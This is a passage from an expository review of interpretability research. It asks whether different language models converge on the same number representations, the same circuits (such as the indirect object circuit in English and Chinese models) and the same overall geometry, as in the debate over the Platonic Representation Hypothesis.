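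A low κ also doesn't always mean that the information is missing. On the original text, the probe's κ was 96.1 at T = 2 but only 63.5 at T = 5, where its accuracy was about 71%. The last digit determines the remainder after division by 5, and the probe for the last digit was 87% accurate. The embeddings therefore contain more information about n mod 5 than its linear probe recovered. One likely reason is that this probe has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 into the same class, although their embeddings may be far apart.

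To see whether the classes matter for performance, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on addition. The one trained on the original text learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers faster than the one trained on resampled numbers. But resampling also removes anything else a model could learn about numbers from their context, such as which ones are large, so the separable classes may not be why the first model learned faster.

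### Changing the architecture and the optimizer

The same text can also lead to different results in different networks. Fu and colleagues trained several designs on the unaltered corpus, including the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, and two more recent recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. They used two optimizers (the rules that turn prediction errors into changes to the weights), the long-established AdamW and the newer Muon.

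| Design | κ at T = 10 with Muon | κ at T = 10 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | Not reported | Near chance |

All of them had the three peaks. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw token frequencies, so its embeddings may encode little about numbers except how common they are.

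Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. Adding residual connections, which give it a running total like a transformer's, raised its κ from chance to 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10. Recurrence was evidently not the obstacle, since Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent too.

Switching the transformer from Muon to AdamW lowered its score by 13.3 points, almost exactly as much as cutting its text into 64-token windows did. Neither optimizer was better for every design. Two publicly released models usually differ in data, design and optimizer, so a difference of this size between them would not show that the data caused it.

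### Learning from addition alone

Separable classes can also arise from training on data other than text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random initial weights on only addition problems, using two seeds with each optimizer. All the models trained on problems with up to nine digits developed sharp peaks and nearly perfect probe scores at T = 2, 5 and 10. When the problems had at most three digits, the peaks varied with the optimizer and the seed, and probe scores stayed near chance.

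The explanation lies in how the tokenizer splits numbers. A long number becomes several tokens of up to three digits each. To add 457,812 and 126,345, the model must work out two answer tokens:

812 + 345 = 1,157, so the last token is 157 and 1 is carried

457 + 126 + 1 = 584, so the first token is 584

Each answer token is a sum modulo 1000:

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the tokens to add and γᵢ is the carry, 0 or 1. Getting this right means getting the remainder right for every divisor of 1000, including 2, 5 and 10. These models also use the same embeddings to read numbers and to score possible answers, so the task puts direct pressure on the embeddings.

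In the three-digit problems, both numbers and their sum each fit into a single token. No sum exceeds 999, so the examples would look the same if the arithmetic were modulo 1,111. The task therefore doesn't determine which representation a model learns, and chance does. With AdamW, only one of the two seeds produced a model that eventually learned to solve sums it had not seen.

The three-digit task also has only about 500,000 distinct problems, and the models were trained on each one roughly a thousand times, so the lack of variety could have been the cause. Fu and colleagues made this less likely with a further experiment, in which they trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model developed the usual peaks and classes when tokens had up to three digits, but developed neither when tokens had up to six digits, which made most numbers single tokens.

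The periods depend on the base in which numbers are written. When the researchers wrote six-digit problems in base 10, probes had perfect accuracy at T = 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they had perfect accuracy at T = 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they stayed at chance, and the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem. A sum modulo 10 splits into sums modulo 2 and 5, and a sum modulo 15 into sums modulo 3 and 5. A sum modulo 16 can't be split this way, because any two factors of 16 greater than 1 share the divisor 2.

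Three bases are too few to establish this explanation. It predicts, for example, that base 12 should behave like base 10, because 12 is 3 × 4, and that base 9 should behave like base 16. The probes failed in base 16, but the model may still use a periodic solution there. Small networks learn circles for addition modulo a prime number, which can't be split into smaller factors, so the peaks at other frequencies may belong to a solution that these probes don't detect.

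### Copying the corpus or sharing a computation

Fu and colleagues compare the peaks to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses. Their online walkthrough of *Convergent Evolution* describes a convergent trait as evidence of "a shared constraint, not a shared ancestor". Inheritance can be ruled out for models as different as Mamba and GloVe, but the comparison with eyes is less convincing, because the corpus already contains the peaks, while light contains nothing like an eye. The peaks are more like a pollutant that two unrelated species of fish absorb from the same lake.

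The peaks still count as convergence, since independent training runs reach them because of something their environments share. But they aren't evidence that the models compute anything in the same way. The peaks can also have different causes. The addition problems used randomly chosen numbers, so round numbers should be no more common than others, and the peaks in those models presumably came from the task. We can't tell from a spectrum alone whether a peak comes from the task or from the corpus.

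The separable classes are stronger evidence, because the raw frequencies don't produce them. Fu and colleagues tested eight public models with 124 million to 671 billion weights, and κ was at least 98.4 at T = 2, 5 and 10 in all of them. Agreement was much weaker for other divisors. At T = 3, κ was slightly below zero in GPT-2 but 99.8 in the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. At T = 7, seven of the eight models were near chance, while the largest, DeepSeek-V3, reached 84.4. The models differ in size, design and data, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the differences.

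In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that wave-like number representations are "almost perfectly universal" across the eight models they compared from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. One of their main results is that every model had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect, so the perfect agreement is a result of that choice. The frequencies still overlapped much more for numbers than for other tokens, but the uneven use of numbers in text would produce shared frequencies anyway.

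They also left out models with more than 30 billion weights because of hardware limits, which excluded a known exception. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, had found that the number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B show little of the wave pattern. The model still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Good arithmetic evidently doesn't require the usual pattern in the embeddings, though the model might build something similar in later layers.

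Interventions provide better evidence about what models use. Štefánik and colleagues took multiplication and division problems that a model got wrong and shifted its activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors, depending on the layer. These figures are upper estimates because the researchers picked the best shift strength for each layer, but they suggest that later parts of the model use the pattern.

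In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced a whole computation in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes five months after November, the model first adds 11 and 5 with a general mechanism for base-10 addition, then converts 16 into the fourth month, April. It uses the same mechanism for days of the week and hours, and the researchers isolated 28 neurons that write the waves for the sum. They studied only one model and warn against assuming that others work the same way. Researchers would have to repeat this analysis on models trained on different corpora to show that the models converge on the same algorithm.

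Even a single model can represent the same numerical information along different directions. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports that planes with a period of 10 in a model's late layers aligned only weakly, although they carried compatible information. Two models could therefore share the same period and classes even if a probe direction from one were useless in the other.

### Predicting circles from word statistics

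Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, predicting representations from the statistics of a corpus. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) did this for months, years and places in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. Karkada and colleagues trace both shapes to a symmetry in text. For months, the symmetry is that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year.

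Their theory concerns simple word embeddings such as word2vec, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. For words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

M(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. M is positive when the words occur together more often than chance would produce. The embeddings reproduce the strongest patterns in this table, its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of values v that the table only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and a larger λ means a stronger pattern.

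The four seasons make a small example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

One eigenvector gives all four seasons the same value, so it doesn't affect their arrangement. Of the other three, the two with the largest eigenvalues are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with λ = 0.9. Using these as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in the right order. The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has λ = 0.3. The calculation uses only how often the words occur together, with no information about the calendar.

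By the same reasoning, the twelve months should form a circle with smaller, faster waves added to it. Years don't wrap around, so they should form an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and in the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer. They also found departures from the symmetry, such as kinks in the word embeddings' curve of years at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in unusual detail.

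They then removed the most obvious cause of the circle by setting the association between every pair of months in the Wikipedia statistics to zero, as if months occurred near each other only by chance. Word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near "December" than near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

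An experimenter who deletes the direct evidence for a representation from a corpus may find the representation intact and wrongly conclude that it doesn't depend on the data. When Fu and colleagues swapped numbers, the classes weakened but didn't disappear, which is a milder case of the same problem. Only resampling, which removed every association at once, reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

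The symmetry argument has less support in large language models. Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings and tested the removal of months only in those embeddings; they did not retrain a transformer on altered text. Pairwise statistics also can't account for everything transformers learn about numbers. In Fu and colleagues' tests, word2vec reached a κ of 29.3 at T = 10, compared with 85.4 for the best transformer trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Even the transformer that never saw two numbers together reached 45.0.

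## One grammatical task in an English-only and a Chinese-only model

The number experiments all used versions of the same English text. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the circuits of two models whose training data differed more, one trained on English and the other on Chinese. This is an early result from two small models, but it compares circuits across corpora more directly than the studies of induction heads do.

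The task is indirect object identification. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Susan is the subject of the second sentence and Mary is its indirect object. Both names appear in the prompt, so the model has to use the fact that "Susan" appears twice.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-2 small does this. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences it gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name. It uses a circuit of 26 heads, of seven types, that together find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

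| Type of head | Active at | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "and" | Attends to the first "Susan" and labels "and" as coming after it |
| Duplicate token | Second "Susan" | Attends to the first "Susan" and passes on its position |
| Induction | Second "Susan" | Finds the label on "and", which gives the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition | "to" | Attends to the second "Susan" and turns the name movers away from "Susan" |
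| Name mover | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its score |
| Backup name mover | "to" | Takes over the copying if researchers switch off the name movers |

An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with keys from the positions available to it. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) change the name movers' queries so that they no longer match "Susan" well.

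The S-inhibition heads mostly receive information about position. When Wang and colleagues altered the position that the duplicate token and induction heads passed on, this had at least 88% of the effect of altering the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Identifying an earlier word by its position doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so the same procedure could plausibly work in another language.

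### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find these heads. In ordinary activation patching, replacing an activation affects everything computed from it. Path patching replaces the activation only along chosen connections, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

The measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "Susan". A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "Susan".

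Suppose a model's logit difference is 3. Head H adds 1 to it directly and also passes information to a second head, which adds another 1.5. The replacement activations come from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, so they contain nothing that favours "Mary".

| Where the replacement reaches | Logit difference (invented) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3.0 |
| Everything after H | 0.5 |
| Only the output | 2.0 |
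| Only the second head | 1.5 |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, the name movers and negative name movers. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued in this way towards the input.

They tested the finished circuit in three ways. For faithfulness, they ran the circuit with every other attention head held at an average value, and it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. For minimality, they checked that every head in the circuit contributed at least 1% under some condition. For completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two responded alike. The circuit passed with random sets of heads, but a search found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original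 logit difference, so the circuit is still missing something.

### GPT-2 small and a Chinese model

For the Chinese-only model, Zhang and colleagues chose a distilled version of CPM-Generate, which has the same architecture and number of parameters as GPT-2 small. They had ChatGPT translate 15 sentence templates and the names, and native speakers checked the results.

| | GPT-2 small (English) | CPM (Chinese) |
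|---|---|---|
| Correct name more probable than the other name | 99.5% | 84.5% |
| Correct name ranked first among all tokens | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Layers with name movers | 9 and 10 | 8, 9 and 11 |
| Layers with heads that lower a name's score | 10 and 11 | 11 |

Path patching revealed nearly the same circuit in both models. The Chinese model has previous token, duplicate token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads, and they connect in the same order. Zhang and colleagues switched off an S-inhibition head in layer 7 of the Chinese model. As the account of GPT-2 predicts, the name movers then promoted both names instead of favouring the correct one.

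The matching heads are at similar depths, so in Trott's terms the two circuits correspond in function, in how their parts relate, and roughly in position. One name mover in layer 11 of the Chinese model copies both names, which may partly explain why the model makes more mistakes.

### Negative name movers and copy suppression

Zhang and colleagues report one difference between the models. They found no negative name movers in the Chinese model but did find what they call a copy suppression head, which lowers the score of the repeated name. This head takes its information from the duplicate token heads rather than the S-inhibition heads.

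*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that both negative name movers in GPT-2 small are copy suppression heads, although the two labels suggest different functions. When earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, such a head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more probable.

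McDougall and colleagues studied one of the two heads on ordinary web text. When they removed everything it did except copy suppression, what remained accounted for 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions. In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head reduces the model's prediction of "Mary". The head appears specific to names only because researchers first found it in a task about names.

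In GPT-2, then, both labels describe one function. It is less clear whether the Chinese head shares this function, because it lowers the score of the wrong, repeated name, which helps the model, while the GPT-2 heads lower the score of the right one. The same rule could produce both results if the earlier layers of the Chinese model often predict the repeated name. Alternatively, the Chinese head may lower the score of any repeated name regardless of what the earlier layers predict, which would be a different function. Researchers could test this by patching the earlier layers so that they predict the other name. A copy suppression head should then lower that name's score instead.

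### English and Chinese inside one model

Zhang and colleagues also ran the task in both languages on BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They recorded how often each head made a sizeable contribution across 50 sentences in each language. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages and 0.48 between the English version of this task and an English past-tense task. Which heads contributed therefore depended more on the task than on the language.

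The study doesn't report the correlation between two sets of English sentences for the same task, so we can't tell how close 0.72 is to the highest value we could expect. Some heads were active in both tasks and both languages. These heads may be useful for almost any text, which would raise both correlations.

The English and Chinese versions of the past-tense task require different things. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", an English model has to produce "walked", while a Chinese model can repeat the verb unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2-0.5B because it handled the Chinese version better than BLOOM. Heads in layer 21 copied the verb in both languages. Two heads in layer 19 favoured past-tense verbs in general, and at least one of them was often active in English but not in Chinese.

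The feed-forward blocks in the last few layers also mattered only in English. With them switched off, the correct verb ranked first in 18% of English sentences, down from 58%. The Chinese share stayed at about 25%, although it had less room to fall. The extra English components are an adaptation, since Chinese verbs have no past-tense form. The separation between the languages isn't complete, because the layer 19 heads also favoured Chinese verbs with the suffix 了 (*le*), which often marks a completed action.

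These multilingual results can't show convergence, because both languages shaped the same weights and a head used for both developed only once. Only the comparison of GPT-2 with the Chinese model involves separately trained networks.

### How much two models can show

The similarity between those two models is better evidence than the difference. A chain of specialized heads that connect in the same order is unlikely to arise twice by chance. But with only one model per language, the difference in the suppressing heads could come from either the language or the random seed.

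Both models also have the same architecture, which may favour this solution. Zhang and colleagues say only that the Chinese model is distilled, meaning that it was trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The Chinese model is still independent of GPT-2 if its teacher was Chinese and it started from random weights, but it could have inherited part of the circuit if its weights came from another trained model.

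The search may make the two circuits look more alike than they are. Zhang and colleagues tested every head for its effect, but they identified the heads' roles with tests that Wang's team had designed for GPT-2. They don't report faithfulness, completeness or minimality for the Chinese circuit, so they may have missed a pathway that has no counterpart in GPT-2.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) later added Spanish, French and Portuguese to the task, but within multilingual models. In mGPT, the four languages used many of the same heads, but part of the information passing between the heads was specific to each language. Circuits differed more between less closely related languages, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance on the language family tree. This correlation is based on only six language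 pairs, although Gemma-2 2B showed a similar pattern.

The other extension looks at separately trained models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Curt Tigges and colleagues that followed the indirect object circuit through training in Pythia models of several sizes. The algorithm stayed stable while the heads that carried it out changed. Because the Pythia models all learned from the same English-dominated corpus, this shows robustness to size and training time rather than to language. Neither extension replaces repeating the original comparison with several seeds per language.

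### When two circuits count as the same

Whether two models have "nearly the same circuit" depends on how sameness is measured. One way is to compare the circuits' edges, the connections between components. Their overlap is usually measured with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits with 100 edges each, 60 of them shared, have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

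Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether low overlap means different mechanisms. They used a copying task in which a model sees five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and must produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a control set that followed the natural frequencies. A search algorithm then removed every edge that made little difference to the output. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

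Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped more than those from different bands, which suggests that they were specialized by frequency, but the gap was at most 0.032. In the largest model, even circuits from the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385. The search finds a somewhat different set of edges each time, even in the same model.

The researchers then started from the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges were specialized, they should help mainly with words from their own band. The measure was

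transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other conditions) / (gain on the edges' own condition)

A value near 0 would indicate specialization, and a value of 1 would mean that the edges help equally everywhere. The values ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the different circuits carry out the same computation, and they compare the extra edges to Gould's spandrels, biological traits that are by-products rather than adaptations. Their method can detect real differences, as it did in six small transformers that had learned to switch between two rules, where the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

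Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, come closer to the opposite conclusion. They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of name. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant also works on another, using the score

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

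where m is the logit difference and "empty" means the model with every component replaced by its activation on an altered prompt. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Matching objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
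| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some circuits transferred poorly between variants of a task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for finding the first of eight objects scored 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, circuits did not transfer both ways in any of the seven pairs of variants. A faithful circuit can also combine different mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues put addition and box problems in one dataset, the search returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box problems. The circuit found using only addition problems scored −0.17 on the box problems.

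The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Changing only how common the words are doesn't change the problem, but adding a third person or rewording the sentence may require different steps. On repeated sequences, the task closest to the copying task, every pair in the second study transferred both ways. The many one-way results are harder to interpret, because one circuit may include the other's mechanism or the two may only partly overlap. Some failures may also come from the search, since the cutoff for failure allowed for noise in the test sentences but not for variation between repeated searches.

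Both studies show that edge overlap is a poor test of whether two circuits are the same. In the second study, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. Even 0.45 is higher than the 0.385 overlap between repeated searches on one task in the largest Pythia model, although the two studies used different search methods.

The same head can work differently on different prompts. Franco and colleagues traced individual sentences in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the subject or the indirect object came first. When the subject comes first, as in the Susan sentence, one of the name movers detects the indirect object as the second item of a pair, but when the indirect object comes first, the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the groups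 depended mainly on wording. A comparison between an English and a Chinese model could therefore give different results depending on the sentences the researchers choose.

Researchers can't compare edges directly between two models, but they can test whether both models fail in the way the shared algorithm predicts. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the indirect object, as in "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Mary had a good day. Susan gave a drink to". With both names repeated, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%. If the Chinese model also works by discarding the repeated name, Chinese versions of these sentences should produce the same contrast.

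### Task, language and model in code

Asking whether two things are the same can also combine several questions with different answers. Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, separated these questions by studying Python and Rust in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The study covered constructs such as loops and imports, 58 in Python and 57 in Rust.

For each construct, Wilam wrote many prompts that used it and many in which its keyword appeared in another role, such as inside a comment. He counted a neuron as dedicated to the construct if it was active for the construct but not for the keyword in other roles. The share of dedicated neurons among all neurons active for the construct measures how much dedicated circuitry the construct has.

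| Question | Result | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Which constructs have the most dedicated circuitry? | The two models' rankings correlate at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust | The task |
| Where is it most distinct? | Around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, and layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek | The model |
| How does it build up for simple keywords such as "break"? | An early spike in Qwen, a gradual rise from about layer 10 in DeepSeek | The model |
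| How much is there on average? | Two to three times as much for Rust as for Python in both models | The language |

The depths differ between Qwen and DeepSeek but are similar in GPT-2 and the Chinese model, which share an architecture. Qwen and DeepSeek have different architectures, which may explain the difference. But they also differ in training data and initial weights, and Wilam notes that the study's design can't separate these causes. Both models also handle both languages, so the study compares languages within each model rather than models trained on different corpora.

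The measure shows how many neurons respond to a construct, but not what they compute, so similar rankings don't establish a shared algorithm. Wilam counted a neuron as active when its absolute value exceeded 0.5. This cutoff can be stricter in one model than in another if their activations differ in size, which could shift the layer where the circuitry appears most distinct. Wilam tested the neurons' causal effects only for Python in Qwen. Of the seven constructs with reported results, four clearly depended on their dedicated neurons, two gave marginal results and one failed the test.

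## The overall geometry of representations across models

To compare circuits, researchers have to take one task at a time and find matching parts in each model. They can avoid both steps by comparing geometry, meaning which inputs each model places close together. This lets them compare hundreds of models, including image models with text models. The results have led to the broadest claim of convergence in the field, which was still disputed in late 2026.

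### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they differ in design, training data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, images and text are the shadows, and more capable models are supposed to represent more of the world that casts the shadows.

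Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by how many of 19 image tasks each could solve. The models that solved the most tasks arranged images in more similar ways than the weaker models did. Huh and colleagues then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images.

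They suggest three causes:

- More tasks: every task and training example rules out some representations, so fewer are left that work for all of them.
- More capacity: if a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it.
- A bias towards simple solutions: a large network could fit its data in many ways, but training favours simple ones, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with size.

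They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world, in which every event produces exactly one image and one caption and neither loses any information. Two images then occur near each other exactly as often as their captions do. In models that learn to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs, the inner product of two representations approaches, up to a constant, the co-occurrence measure M from which Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months. M is the same for images and captions, so an image model and a caption model trained this way end up with the same geometry.

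Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only when no information is lost. Philosophical critics object to the appeal to reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), correlations between models can't establish what their representations are about. For example, two models could represent photographs of wolves similarly because both respond to the snow in the background.

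### Neighbour overlap and centered kernel alignment

Most of the dispute concerns two measures. Neighbour overlap finds the k nearest neighbours of each input in both models and counts how many they share:

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k, summed over the n inputs

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in model A. Unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1) by chance.

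Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all the similarities between inputs. Let K(i, j) be the inner product of the activations for inputs i and j in model A, and L(i, j) the same for model B. After shifting both tables so that every row and column averages zero,

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²)

with each sum running over all pairs. Identical arrangements score 1, even if one is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other.

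Suppose two models each place five words along a line:

| Word | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, car | dog, car | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | cat, car | cat, car | 2 |
| car | 10 | 3 | bus, lorry | bus, dog | 1 |
| bus | 11 | 4 | car, lorry | car, dog | 1 |
| lorry | 13 | 20 | bus, car | bus, car | 2 |

With k = 2, the models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.8, compared with 0.5 by chance. With k = 1, every nearest neighbour matches and the overlap is 1. When each model has a single coordinate, CKA is the squared correlation between the positions. Here it is only 0.49, because A separates the animals from the vehicles, while B separates the lorry from everything else.

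Huh and colleagues used neighbour overlap with k = 10 because CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argue that exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The overlap between language and vision models reached 0.16 (chance is about 0.01 and the maximum is 1). They leave open whether this is strong or poor agreement.

### Correcting for the size of the models

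Larger models can appear more similar for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such reasons, width and depth, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Width matters because unrelated points in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two similarity tables look alike, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. This raises CKA even for random data. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours (k) and the number of inputs (n). Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances for a high score.

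To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image and recomputed the highest score, many times over. They took the value c that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c

The correction can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with c = 0.50, and a large one scores 0.70 with c = 0.66. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.12, so the larger model now appears less aligned.

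Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the images and captions from the original study. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability; afterwards it was 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Further tests showed that the models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since identical geometry would imply identical neighbourhoods.

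### Larger test sets

In a collection of only 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are not very close to it. The nearest picture to a car, for example, may be the only other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the original 1,024 inputs but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million image–caption pairs, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. In the larger collection, the vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about a car of the same make.

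The overlap stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Pairs of models of the same modality also kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure doesn't collapse for every pair. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They reply to Gröger and colleagues that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration was coarse too.

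More detailed captions closed only part of the gap. On ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language models stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. At that length, it was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by comparing the full ranking of distances.

They also checked the original trend in 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, models stronger than those in the original study did not follow the line fitted to the earlier ones, and their agreement with a vision model appeared to level off. The trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to text prediction, so whether it has stopped depends on how researchers measure ability.

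### Shared structure and shared distances

Of the measures Gröger and colleagues compared, neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances. They connected each model's inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point, and counted the links the two trees shared. In the five-word example, both models have the same tree: cat–dog, dog–car, car–bus and bus–lorry.

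Across the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap remained above chance after calibration and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods to global structure. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depended on how well its length matched in the two models:

weight = exp(−|log (length in A / length in B)| / τ)

with lengths first put on a common scale. A smaller τ demands a closer match.

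| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At τ = 0.01, even a 10% mismatch counts as almost no agreement, so the drop to about 5% is less striking than it looks. Agreement also rose less with model size as τ fell, which is a better reason to doubt that distances converge.

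### Criteria of different strength

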